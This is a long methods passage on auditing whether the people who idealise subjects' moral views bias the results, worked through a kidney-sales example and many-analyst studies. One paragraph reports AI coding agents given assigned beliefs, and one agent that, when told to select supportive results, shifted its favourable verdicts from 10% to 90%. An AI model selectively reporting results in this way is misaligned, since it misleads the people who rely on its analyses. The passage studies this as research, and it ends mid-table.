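The invented results below come from two builders, one at 8 on the original scale and one at 2. Each idealised three subjects twice. Amina, the new subject, starts at the midpoint.

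| Subject | Builder at 8 | Builder at 2 | Gap between the builders' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (starts at 3) | 6 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Daniel (starts at 7) | 7.5 and 7.5 | 7 and 8 | 0 |
| Amina (starts at 5) | 6.5 and 7.5 | 5 and 5 | 2 |

The 12 results average 6. Statisticians measure their total variation by squaring each result's distance from that average and adding the squares, which here gives 40. They can then divide the total by source:

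| Source | Calculation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth's and Daniel's averages, 4.5 and 7.5, are each 1.5 from 6: 8 results × 1.5² | 18 | 45% |
| Builder | The builders' averages, 7 and 5, are each 1 from 6: 12 results × 1² | 12 | 30% |
| Subject-by-builder | With a gap of 2 for everyone, Ruth's and Daniel's results would each move by 1: 8 results × 1² | 8 | 20% |
| Noise | Eight runs are 0.5 from that builder's average for the same subject: 8 results × 0.5² | 2 | 5% |

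Noise also adds a little to the other rows. In this example, it would add about 0.3 to the builder row and 0.7 to the subject-by-builder row even if the builders made no difference. The actual totals in both rows are far larger.

A large subject share means that the results depend mainly on who is being idealised, which is what a user of the procedure would want. But a procedure that returned everyone's starting values unchanged would have a subject share of 100%, so the auditor should also check that the procedure revises at least some values.

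When the builder share is large, one builder's results are consistently higher, and a clinic that changed builders would shift its answers for most subjects. Here the average gap is 2 and the builders are 6 points apart, so average builder dependence is 2/6, or about 0.33.

The subject-by-builder share is large when the gap between the builders varies from person to person. For Ruth, builder dependence is 4/6 (about 0.67), and for Daniel it is zero. The auditor should look for what the most affected subjects have in common. If Ruth's view rests on disgust and Daniel's does not, the builders probably disagree about disgust.

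This row can also show a dependence on the builder that doesn't appear in the averages. Suppose one builder moves everyone to the midpoint, so Ruth and Daniel both end at 5, and another moves everyone away from it, so Ruth ends at 2 and Daniel at 8. Both builders' results average 5, so the builder share is zero, even though each subject's result differs by 3 points between builders.

If noise dominates, the builders cannot reproduce their own results. The auditor then needs more repeats, or a more precise procedure, before saying anything about the builders' views.

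### Builders who differ for other reasons

With only one builder on each side, the auditor can't tell whether the 30% comes from the builders' views on kidney sales or from another difference between them, such as how closely they read transcripts or how much they trust surveys.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), a study of football referees, suggests how much such differences can matter. Twenty-nine research teams analysed the same records of red cards to test whether players with dark skin were more likely to receive them. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means more red cards for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height.

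The full range exaggerates the disagreement, since the two highest estimates were very imprecise and 25 of the 29 teams' estimates were between 0.96 and 1.48. Even so, a reader who saw only one team's result might have concluded either that there was a clear effect or that there was none.

Before they saw the data, the team leaders said how likely they thought it was that referees treat dark-skinned players more harshly. Their answers barely predicted their results (correlation 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.49). Expertise did not explain the spread either, because the more experienced teams disagreed with one another about as much as the others did. The median estimate was 1.31 for teams whose methods other analysts rated more highly and 1.28 for the rest.

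An auditor shouldn't conclude that builders' values make no difference. The confidence interval allows for a moderate correlation, and an expectation about referees is not a moral conviction. The organisers also recruited volunteers through advertisements and word of mouth rather than seeking out opposed camps, and the leaders' average opinion was only mildly in favour of the hypothesis. Every team knew that other analysts would see its work, which may have made it more careful than usual. (Builders in a swap will know this too, so a swap may understate how far they lean when nobody is checking.)

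When the leaders submitted their final reports, the correlation between their opinions and their results had risen to 0.43. Silberzahn and colleagues think the leaders were probably learning from what they had found. An auditor who asked for the builders' views only after the work might mistake similar learning for bias, so the auditor should record those views before the builders see any transcripts.

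The auditor needs several builders on each side to separate the effect of their views from their other differences. Suppose three supporters of kidney sales have average results of 8.5, 7 and 5.5, and three opponents have 6.5, 5 and 3.5. The gap between the sides is 2 points, but the results within each side have a standard deviation of 1.5. The gap's standard error is 1.5 × √(2/3), or about 1.2, so chance could easily explain the gap. If the supporters had instead averaged 7.3, 7 and 6.7, and the opponents 5.3, 5 and 4.7, the gap would still be 2 points, but its standard error would be about 0.25. The builders' views, or something that goes with those views, would then be the likely cause.

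### Changing one decision at a time

In a *partial swap*, the auditor replaces one of a builder's decisions with another builder's and keeps the rest. The organisers of the red-card study did something similar. One team's leader suspected that some teams had found no significant effect because they controlled for each player's league and club. The data recorded only the player's league and club at the time of collection, and many players had probably moved during their careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to repeat their analyses without them, then let each team choose which version to report.

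An auditor could use the same method on Ruth, whose results differ by 4 points between the two builders. Suppose they made different decisions about only two things, whether to discount her disgust and which arguments to show her:

| | Arguments chosen by the builder at 8 | Arguments chosen by the builder at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust discounted, as the builder at 8 prefers | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Disgust kept, as the builder at 2 prefers | 4.5 | 2.5 |

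If the auditor starts from the procedure of the builder at 8, keeping Ruth's disgust lowers her by 2 points and changing the arguments lowers her by 1, a total of 3, which is less than the full gap of 4. If the auditor starts from the other builder's procedure, discounting disgust raises her by 3 and changing the arguments raises her by 2, a total of 5. The totals differ because the choice of arguments matters more to Ruth while she still feels the disgust. The auditor should report the changes in both directions. Their averages are 2.5 points for disgust and 1.5 for the arguments, which together account for the whole gap.

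Real procedures involve more decisions. The decision log lists eight, which can be combined in 256 ways. The auditor can instead change one decision at a time, which takes 16 extra runs, eight starting from each builder's procedure.

Sometimes a single decision explains almost all of the variation in results. When the agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment estimated the trend in trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares accounted for 95% of the variance in their answers. For a question about market efficiency, no single choice accounted for more than 17%. An auditor who finds that no single choice explains most of the variance should not expect to remove the gap by correcting one step.

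Builders may also apply a rule badly if they disagree with it. A builder who thinks disgust is irrelevant might keep Ruth's disgust in the record, as instructed, but give it hardly any weight. The builder who prefers a rule should therefore write it and carry out the step it governs.

### When builders agree

Agreement between builders who hold opposed views on kidney sales is more reassuring than agreement between allies. But they may still share a culture or training, and swapping builders won't reveal a bias they all share. For example, they might all have studied medical ethics in countries that ban the trade, and learned there that the main question is whether a seller consents freely. Supporters and opponents might then agree about a subject who believes that her body belongs to God, because neither group thought to ask what follows from that belief.

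Adding builders with the same background does little to fix this. If the errors of any two builders have a correlation of r, the average of n builders is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten builders are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and recruiting more can never raise that above 2.

The problem is particularly serious if the builders are copies of one language model, since an auditor can easily produce thousands of results that all depend on the same training. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu warn in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) that AI analysts may share blind spots for this reason. The agents in the stock market experiment also used a narrower range of methods than human researchers did on the same hypotheses.

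The auditor should therefore ask how the builders came to agree. If two builders both put Ruth at 6 after relying on the same three studies of donors, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the studies themselves. Their agreement is stronger evidence if one relied on the medical studies and the other on Ruth's beliefs about debt and consent.

### Comparing builders who share only some subjects

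A full swap soon becomes expensive. Eight builders and 40 subjects require 320 idealisations before any repeats. Exam boards have a similar problem, because some examiners are harsher than others and no examiner can mark every essay. Researchers in educational measurement use *rater-severity models* to estimate how harsh each examiner is from the essays that examiners have in common. One widely used version is the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s:

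ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = ability − task difficulty − severity − step difficulty

Here P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that an examiner gives an essay the mark k. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the essay gets k rather than the mark below it. These odds rise with the candidate's ability and fall if the task is harder, the examiner is more severe or the step up to mark k is more demanding. In an audit, the subject's idealised position would replace ability, and the builder's lean, with its sign reversed, would replace severity.

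The model has the same limit as a builder swap: it can show that one examiner is harsher than the others, but not that all of them are too harsh. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, so a severity of 0.5 means 0.5 above that panel's average. An auditor who uses the method on builders can likewise describe a builder's lean only relative to the other builders.

The method saves work because the auditor can compare builders through a chain of shared subjects. Suppose one builder puts a subject 2 points higher than a second builder does, and the second puts another subject 1 point higher than a third does. The auditor can infer that the first builder leans 3 points higher than the third, even though they share no subjects. If each of the 40 subjects goes to only two builders, the audit needs 80 idealisations.

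This inference assumes that the gap between two builders is the same for every subject. In the earlier example, the gap was 4 for Ruth and 0 for Daniel, so the estimate would depend on which of them the builders shared. The auditor should have each pair of builders share several subjects with different starting values. The chain must also connect the two camps. If builders who support sales idealised only people like Daniel, and builders who oppose sales idealised only people like Ruth, the auditor could not tell whether a difference in the results came from the builders or from the subjects.

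### Recruiting builders with the help of opponents

Auditors who ask colleagues to suggest builders will probably hear about people who share their training. They can widen the pool through *adversarial collaboration*, which Kahneman championed in psychology. In this method, researchers who disagree about a question design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side.

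In a builder swap, supporters and opponents of kidney sales would agree on the subjects, the interview questions and how large a gap would count as a problem. Each camp would nominate builders, and neither could reject the other's nominees for their views. Someone both camps trust would hold the transcripts and the results.

The auditor can also ask the camps to nominate people who reject the terms of their debate. A builder who thinks nobody owns their body will notice different things in Ruth's transcript than a builder who asks only whether sellers consent. Builders from Iran, which allows paid kidney donation, might not share assumptions common to both camps in countries that ban it.

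People who agree to work with their opponents may be more moderate than those who refuse, so the gap between opposing collaborators may understate the gap between the wider camps. The collaborators should also stop talking to each other once the idealising begins. After the red-card teams discussed their results, the standard deviation of their leaders' opinions fell from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale. The leaders may have learned from the discussion, but an auditor could not tell that from conformity.

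### Assigning the views

Even a well-matched swap has one weakness. Builders already hold their views, and opponents of kidney sales may also differ from supporters in religion, profession or age. Researchers can't randomly assign convictions to people, but they can assign them to copies of a language model. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave otherwise identical AI agents opposed beliefs about four scientific questions, with 20 agents for each belief, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. On whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposed views. The groups' results were almost the same in the first round, grew apart over ten rounds as the agents chose what to try next, and grew further apart when each agent selected one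 of its 100 analyses to report. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and welfare attitudes. Belief alone had less effect in experiments by Bertran and colleagues, where describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible shifted agents' conclusions only modestly. Telling the agents to look for support shifted their conclusions much more. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that an instruction to select supportive results left one agent's estimates essentially unchanged but raised the share of its verdicts in favour of the hypothesis from 10% to 90%.

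Because the agents differed only in the assigned belief, other traits cannot explain the gap as they might with people. But the belief was a short paragraph of instructions. An agent that has just read why kidney sales are wrong may exaggerate that view, or give it up sooner than a person who has held it for twenty years and defended it to friends. Both groups also run on the same model, so their results share any bias its training produced. Analysing a survey also does not require the builder to decide whether disgust should count. An auditor could use such agents to find which decisions are most sensitive to a builder's stance and then test those decisions with human builders, but should not treat the agents' gap as an estimate of β for people.

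## Correlating builders' views with their results

A researcher can assign a belief to an AI agent, but human builders already have their own views. So to estimate β for people, an auditor can run a correlation audit across many builders. The audit can use the same transcripts as a builder swap, though it usually needs more builders.

### Running the audit

1. Measure each builder's view on kidney sales, from 0 to 10, before the builder sees a transcript. Someone outside the project should collect the answers and replace the names with codes, because builders may hide a view that their colleagues dislike.
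2. Fix in advance which results count as favouring which view. Each builder can say which verdict on Ruth they would most like to see.
3. Collect one result per builder. Builders may try several versions, but each must name one as final. If they idealise several subjects, the auditor gives everyone the same subjects and averages each builder's results.
4. Estimate the slope of the results on the builders' views, which is β in the model.
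5. Report the slope with its uncertainty, whether or not it differs clearly from zero.

Suppose ten builders idealise Ruth and report these invented results:

| Builder's position | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for Ruth | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Both rows average 5. For each builder, the auditor multiplies the position's distance from 5 by the result's distance from 5, and the ten products add up to 32. The positions' squared distances from 5 add up to 80. The slope is 32/80 = 0.4, so replacing a builder at 1 with one at 9 would raise Ruth's result by about 3.2 points.

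The results scatter widely around that line, so the slope has a standard error of about 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.78. Changing the builder from 1 to 9 might therefore move Ruth by anywhere from 0.2 to 6.2 points. Reporting only the 3.2-point estimate would make the audit look far more precise than it is.

### How many builders the audit needs

The correlation between the two rows is 0.65. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line.) That sounds high, but if views had no effect at all, ten builders would still produce a correlation beyond 0.63 in one direction or the other about one time in 20. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level therefore ignores anything smaller. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the true correlation has to be higher still:

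| Builders | Smallest correlation that passes the test | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 71 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

To use the table, the auditor has to convert β into a correlation. Suppose β is 0.6, the builders' positions have a standard deviation of 2, and everything else that affects the results adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.5. The variation due to the builders' views then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the results have a total standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.5²), or about 1.92. The correlation is therefore 1.2/1.92, or about 0.62. An audit would miss a correlation of this size nearly half the time with ten builders but would almost always find it with 30.

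The spread of views matters as much as the number of builders. If the auditor recruits people who mostly agree, so that their positions have a standard deviation of 1, the same β produces a correlation of only 0.37. With thirty builders, the auditor would then detect that correlation little more than half the time. Looking for builders at 1 and 9 takes less effort than adding dozens more at 6 and 7.

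Small audits also inflate the correlations they detect. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the auditor has ten builders, any positive estimate that passes the significance test must be more than twice the true value. An auditor who publishes only the audits that pass will therefore overstate builder dependence.

### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

In the closest real case to such an audit, researchers estimated the empirical effect of immigration on public opinion, rather than what anyone would value after reflection.

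In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), teams of researchers tested whether immigration reduces public support for government welfare programmes. Each team first reproduced a well-known study that had found no effect, then designed its own tests using surveys from as many as 31 countries between 1985 and 2016. The teams submitted a plan before running their models, and the organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found. In total, 158 researchers in 71 teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates.

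Before the analysis, the researchers rated their views on their country's immigration laws from 0 (make them tougher) to 6 (relax them). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. The organisers could see who gave which answer, so some researchers may have hidden their opposition to immigration.

Borjas and Breznau later tested whether these answers predicted the estimates. They had not planned the test when the project began, so their paper calls the evidence exploratory. Dolan (2026) reports in *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* that Borjas noticed the correlation in the public data and that Breznau at first expected it to be a fluke.

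They counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate teams. They interpret an estimate of 0.01 to mean that support for welfare programmes rises by 1 percentage point when immigrants' share of the population rises by 1 percentage point.

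Estimates averaged 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The raw gap of 0.033 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is small compared with the spread of the estimates, the middle 80% of which ran from −0.071 to 0.052. The teams differed more in their extreme results. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

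Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline. The gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams rose to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15. They also tried two other ways of measuring a team's view:

| Measure of the team's view | Adjusted gap between the two ends | Standard error |
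|---|---|---|
| Members' average answer, from 1 to 6 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Share of members on each side | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Three categories of team | 0.085 | 0.031 |

A correlation audit would normally use the average answer, which gives the weakest result, 1.9 standard errors from zero. In a simple regression on 71 teams, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22, well below the 0.33 that a sample of that size can reliably detect. There are good reasons to use the other measures. For instance, a team whose members answer 6, 3 and 3 has the same average as one whose members all answer 4, but only the first includes someone with a strong view. Even so, an auditor should choose the measure before seeing which one gives the largest gap.

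### How the teams' choices produced the gap

Every team had the same data, so any effect of its members' views had to pass through its decisions. Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to combinations of five:

- whether to merge the survey's questions about different programmes into one measure;
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net arrivals;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
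- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these options. For each one, Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate it produced. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. When they replaced each estimate with the average for its combination, the gap between the two kinds of team was 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. When they measured a team's views by the share of its members on each side, the figure was 54%.

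These percentages may be too high. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, some combinations probably had only one or two users, so the average for such a combination is mostly those teams' own results. An average calculated from a team's estimate will appear to explain that estimate. An auditor can avoid this by leaving the team out when calculating the average for its combination, or by having other builders run the combination.

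Other participants also rated descriptions of the models, without knowing the team or its results. Moderate teams averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, against 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau see this as a sign that ideology lowers the quality of research, but they add that reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional one could be closer to the truth. An auditor can't use peer approval to decide which builder idealised Ruth correctly, because those peers may also prefer conventional designs.

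Some of the variation may have come from the question itself. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because the effect of new arrivals on support for pensions differs from the effect of settled immigrants on support for housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that wide variation remained after they adjusted for the measures each team had used. They estimate that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation, so most of the variation was between estimates from the same team.

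There is a strong reason to collect one result per builder. The median team submitted 12 estimates and one submitted 124, so without a correction that team would have counted 124 times. Borjas and Breznau gave each estimate less weight the more its team had submitted. Builders can also answer different questions about Ruth, with one reporting how she would vote and another what would be good for her. The auditor should settle the question beforehand if possible. If the procedure leaves it to the builder, the builder's views can affect the result through that choice, and the auditor should record the choice without correcting for it.

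### Why the first analysis found no effect

Breznau and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the researchers' attitudes and expertise explained almost none of the variation in their results. Borjas and Breznau attribute that conclusion to the statistical model, which controlled for the design choices through which the researchers' views could affect their results.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause affects a result. Suppose that ten supporters of kidney sales and ten opponents idealise Ruth, and that their reports depend only on how they treat her disgust. Builders who discount it report 8, and those who keep it report 3. Eight supporters and two opponents discount it. The supporters' average is (8 × 8 + 2 × 3)/10 = 7, and the opponents' is (2 × 8 + 8 × 3)/10 = 4, a gap of 3 points.

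Now suppose the auditor controls for the treatment of disgust by comparing only builders who treated it alike. Supporters and opponents who discounted it both report 8, and those who kept it both report 3. The 3-point gap disappears, and the auditor concludes that the builders' views make no difference, even though those views account for the whole gap.

All eight decisions in the log are possible mediators, so the auditor should leave them out when estimating total builder dependence. A second analysis can include them to find out which ones mediate the effect.

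This explains only part of the earlier finding. Breznau and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the teams' attitudes and their average estimates even with no design choices held constant. The later paper's raw gap was small too, and its larger gap depends on another control, the researchers' academic discipline.

### Controls that need a reason

An auditor should usually control for a *confounder*, something that affects both the builders' views and their results, as training in economics might. Comparing economists only with economists could then make the gap smaller, but a control can also reveal a gap that the raw figures hide:

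| | Supporters of sales | Opponents of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 8 builders, who report 4 | 2 builders, who report 2 |
| Nurses | 2 builders, who report 7 | 8 builders, who report 5 |
| Average result | 4.6 | 4.4 |

Within each profession, supporters report positions 2 points higher than opponents do, but the overall gap is only 0.2 because most supporters are economists, and economists of either view report lower positions than nurses do. Statisticians call this *suppression*, and it requires profession to affect the results in the opposite direction from the views common in that profession. The auditor should explain why it would, for instance because economists count the sellers' lost earnings and nurses do not.

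Borjas and Breznau argue that disciplines differ in their preferred methods and may also shape political views. They report that controlling for discipline makes the gap large and significant. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduce Borjas and Breznau's numbers but reject their conclusion. They warn that suppression is rare and often means the model is misspecified, and they say the original paper never explains why discipline should have this effect. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their comment at length.

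Their most specific charge concerns how the paper sorted teams by discipline. Suppose an audit includes only one theologian and puts theology in its own category. Discipline can then account for anything unusual in that builder's result, so the builder has no influence on the estimated effect of views. Auspurg and Brüderl say that four teams were effectively excluded in this way, and that their 80 estimates contradict the ideology hypothesis. They call this a coding error and report that the effect is no longer significant after they correct it. They add that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 paper, and that using the 2022 methods also makes the effect indistinguishable from zero.

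According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and found an effect indistinguishable from zero in 81. The other three were the original paper's preferred model and two close variants that it had presented as robustness checks.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is false and that their critics offer no new evidence that would require a correction. They say they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and secondary data. In a version of the reply dated 23 June, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased, because they have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That record deserves attention, but critics may choose to recheck studies that already look doubtful, and it doesn't show whether this model handled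 the four teams properly.

### Counting specifications

In the original paper, Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models combining the options used in their various tables, and ideology had a significant effect in 88.2% of them. The critics found a significant effect in 3 of 84. Each side chose which models it considered reasonable, and the critics' 81 models leave out the choices they had objected to. The models in both counts are not independent tests, because they all use results from the same 71 teams.

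The two sides also used unusual thresholds for significance. In the blog post *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that the original paper starred results with a p-value below 0.10, and that a table in the reply extended this to 0.20. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect.) Several readers answered that economists have long used 0.10, though one of them called 0.20 "hilarious and brazen". Gelman also warns against treating every result that misses a threshold as zero. He writes that even an estimate one standard error from zero is some evidence about direction, as long as nobody has selected it.

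The two sides dispute whether anyone selected the models. Both accept that the association is close to zero in the raw data and appears once the model includes discipline. The original paper reports that two other ways of coding discipline gave similar results, while Auspurg and Brüderl report that the association disappears when the four teams are counted. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the data can't rule out either a modest effect or none, so an auditor should not cite the 0.085 as an established effect of ideology, or the 81 models as proof that ideology had no effect.

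An auditor can prevent much of this argument. Before anyone sees the results, supporters and opponents of kidney sales each list the models they consider reasonable and give a reason for every control. The auditor also checks that no category contains only one builder. The report then gives the slope and interval from every model on either list, and marks the one that both camps chose as the main analysis.

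### Which result each side would want

Even a well-chosen model will give misleading results if it assumes the wrong preferences for the builders. Borjas and Breznau assume that someone who favours immigration would prefer a positive estimate, because social scientists regard support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion. A reader's comment under *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* questions this. The commenter says their libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might *reduce* support for those programmes, so a biased libertarian would lean towards a negative estimate.

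The same problem could arise with Ruth. Suppose the builders must judge whether she would accept a market in which only the state may buy kidneys. Some supporters of sales would welcome a yes because it would mean more transplants, while others would dislike it because they oppose state control. If three-quarters of the builders lean one way with a β of 0.6, and the rest lean the other way just as strongly, the overall slope is about 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the builders split evenly, the slope is zero, and the audit will miss the strong dependence in each builder's judgement.

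For this reason, the auditor asks the builders in the second step which verdict they hope for. When their answers don't match their general positions, the auditor should measure their views by the verdict they hope for. The auditor must decide this before the results arrive, because anyone who can redefine afterwards which verdict the builders wanted can make almost any pattern look like bias.

### When good reasons explain both

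A builder can accept a positive slope and still deny that it shows builders' views influencing their results. Builders may favour kidney sales because the reasons for them are good, and the same reasons might persuade Ruth. The builders' views and the results for Ruth would then have a common cause, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

The auditor can test this when the reasons are factual. Suppose builders who have read the long-term studies of donors favour sales and expect an informed Ruth to do the same, while builders who haven't read them do neither. Before the work begins, the auditor gives all the builders the studies and checks that they understood them. If the studies explain the correlation, the builders' original views should no longer predict their results. Controlling for how much each builder knew at the start is a weaker test, because supporters may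 have sought out favourable studies, which would make their knowledge partly an effect of their views.

Random assignment also removes the common cause, so good reasons can't explain why reviewers preferred one of two otherwise identical reports, or why AI agents with randomly assigned beliefs reached different estimates. But those experiments don't show how much of the slope among human builders comes from good reasons.

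A *moral realist*, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can take the objection further. Suppose kidney sales really are permissible. Perceptive builders see this, and they also see that careful reflection would lead Ruth to the same conclusion. Less perceptive builders get both wrong. A teacher's own answer to a sum correlates in the same way with the answer she expects from a careful pupil, and nobody would call her biased. Giving all the builders the same studies would not remove the correlation, because they differ in moral insight, not factual knowledge. An auditor who pressed them to agree might make the perceptive builders less accurate.

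The realist's explanation could be true, and no correlation can rule it out. But the answer a clinic gets still depends on which of these builders it hires. The explanation would help the clinic only if it could tell which builders were perceptive, and supporters and opponents of kidney sales can both claim to be. Anyone can check the teacher's sum, but checking a builder's moral insight would require another judgement about kidney sales. The slope therefore still measures a risk for anyone who relies on the result, even if some builders made no mistake.

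The explanation also assumes that Ruth's reflection would lead her to the moral truth. Realists need not believe this, since someone can be well informed and consistent and still be wrong about morality. A builder who does believe it should be able to show how Ruth would reach that truth from her own starting values. If one of the steps is that sales are permissible, the builder has supplied the conclusion.

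The builder might answer that anyone who reflects well enough will see the truth, wherever they start. If so, Ruth, Daniel and every other subject should reach the same position, and the builder could have reported it without interviewing them. A builder who holds this view should tell the clinic before the work starts, because the clinic asked what Ruth would value and may not want to pay for the builder's own opinion of kidney sales.

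## Combining the tests and acting on the result

A clinic or ministry that commissions an audit wants one verdict, but the auditor gets three numbers: a tilt from the symmetry check, a gap from the swap and a slope from the correlation audit. One test can pass while another fails, and the combination of results narrows down what went wrong.

The auditor should decide beforehand what counts as passing. Supporters and opponents of kidney sales can agree on a *tolerance*, the largest tilt or gap they are willing to ignore, such as 0.5 points on Ruth's scale. A test passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within 0.5 points of zero, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive, and the auditor needs more subjects or builders. A tilt that doesn't differ significantly from zero isn't enough to pass, because a small audit can miss a large bias.

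### Reading the pattern

| Symmetry check | Builder swap | Possible readings | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The builders share a bias, or one side deserved more correction | Correct the subjects' facts first, and look for a source that all the builders used |
| Passes | Fails | The builder's lean offsets a shared bias, or the builder is a centrist | Run the symmetry check on the other builders too |
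| Fails | Fails | Results depend on the builder's views, perhaps with a shared bias as well | Trace the gap through the decision log |
| Passes | Passes | Any bias is small, or the tests cannot detect it | Test for trivial procedures, and recruit builders with different training |

The second row is easy to misread, because a builder who passes the symmetry check looks neutral. Suppose each point in a builder's position moves the result by 0.2, and compare a case without shared bias to one where a shared bias adds 0.6 to every result:

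| Builder's position | Tilt without shared bias | Tilt with shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The builder at 5 passes in the first case and the builder at 2 passes in the second. Swapping the builders at 2 and 8 gives a gap of 1.2 points in both cases. Checking all three builders shows the auditor where the tilt reaches zero, provided the subjects deserve equal and opposite corrections. If a clinic replaced the passing builder with one at 8, its results would be 0.6 points higher in the first case and 1.2 points higher in the second, so a pass is not a reason to rely on the passing builder alone.

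When both tests fail, the auditor can first compare two opposed builders' symmetry checks, as before, to separate any shared bias from the effect of their views. The auditor can then use partial swaps to find which decisions produce that effect, but not to explain the shared bias, because both builders may have made the decision that caused it.

The correlation audit can also disagree with the swap. If the swap shows a gap between two builders but the audit shows no slope across many, this suggests that the two differ in something other than their views, such as how carefully they read transcripts. If the audit shows a clear slope but the swap shows no gap, it may only mean that the two builders in the swap held similar views.

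### An audit from start to finish

A health ministry wants to know what people would think of paid kidney donation if they understood it better. It has a written procedure and asks an auditor to check it. (All the numbers are invented.)

The auditor recruits 12 builders, six who oppose kidney sales and six who favour them, and records their positions. The 40 subjects form 20 pairs matched on knowledge, certainty and consistency, each with an opponent at 3 and a supporter at 7. A neutral interviewer questions each subject once. Each builder then applies the ministry's procedure to all 40 transcripts, which gives 480 results. Both sides accept a tolerance of 0.5 points.

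| Builder's position | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The six opponents average 5.85 and the six supporters 5.95. The gap of 0.1 has a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3, so the swap passes. The auditor also compares the builders on each group of subjects separately, in case opposite gaps cancel, and finds a gap of 0.1 in each. The slope is 0.014, which means that a builder at 9 would report about 0.1 more than a builder at 1. The interval for that difference is −0.2 to 0.4, so the correlation audit passes too.

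The symmetry check shows a tilt towards supporting sales. On average, the builders moved the opponents of sales from 3 to 4.95 and the supporters from 7 to 6.85, so the tilt is (1.95 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.9. The averages for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives an interval for the tilt from 0.53 to 1.27.

This result matches the first row of the table of patterns and is ambiguous. The opponents may have deserved more correction, or all 12 builders may share a bias. The builders' decision logs suggest a possible source of shared bias, the briefing pack that the ministry's procedure gave everyone. The auditor asks people from both camps who haven't seen any results to inspect the pack. Its stated rule is to include every published study that traced at least 80% of its participants. It describes 14 studies of kidney recipients and two of donors, but six more donor studies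 meet the rule. The two camps write a new pack that includes them.

For the follow-up, the auditor recruits 40 new subjects and pairs them in the same way. An independent interviewer corrects their errors on an agreed list of facts and records their new positions. Three randomly chosen builders from each camp then use the old pack, and the other six use the new one.

If the opponents had made more factual errors, most of the tilt should appear when the interviewer corrects them. If the pack slanted the results, the tilt should appear later and only among builders with the old pack. The tilt should persist with both packs if it came from another source of bias, such as the builders' training, or if the opponents deserved it for poor reasoning.

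| Part of the tilt | Old pack | New pack |
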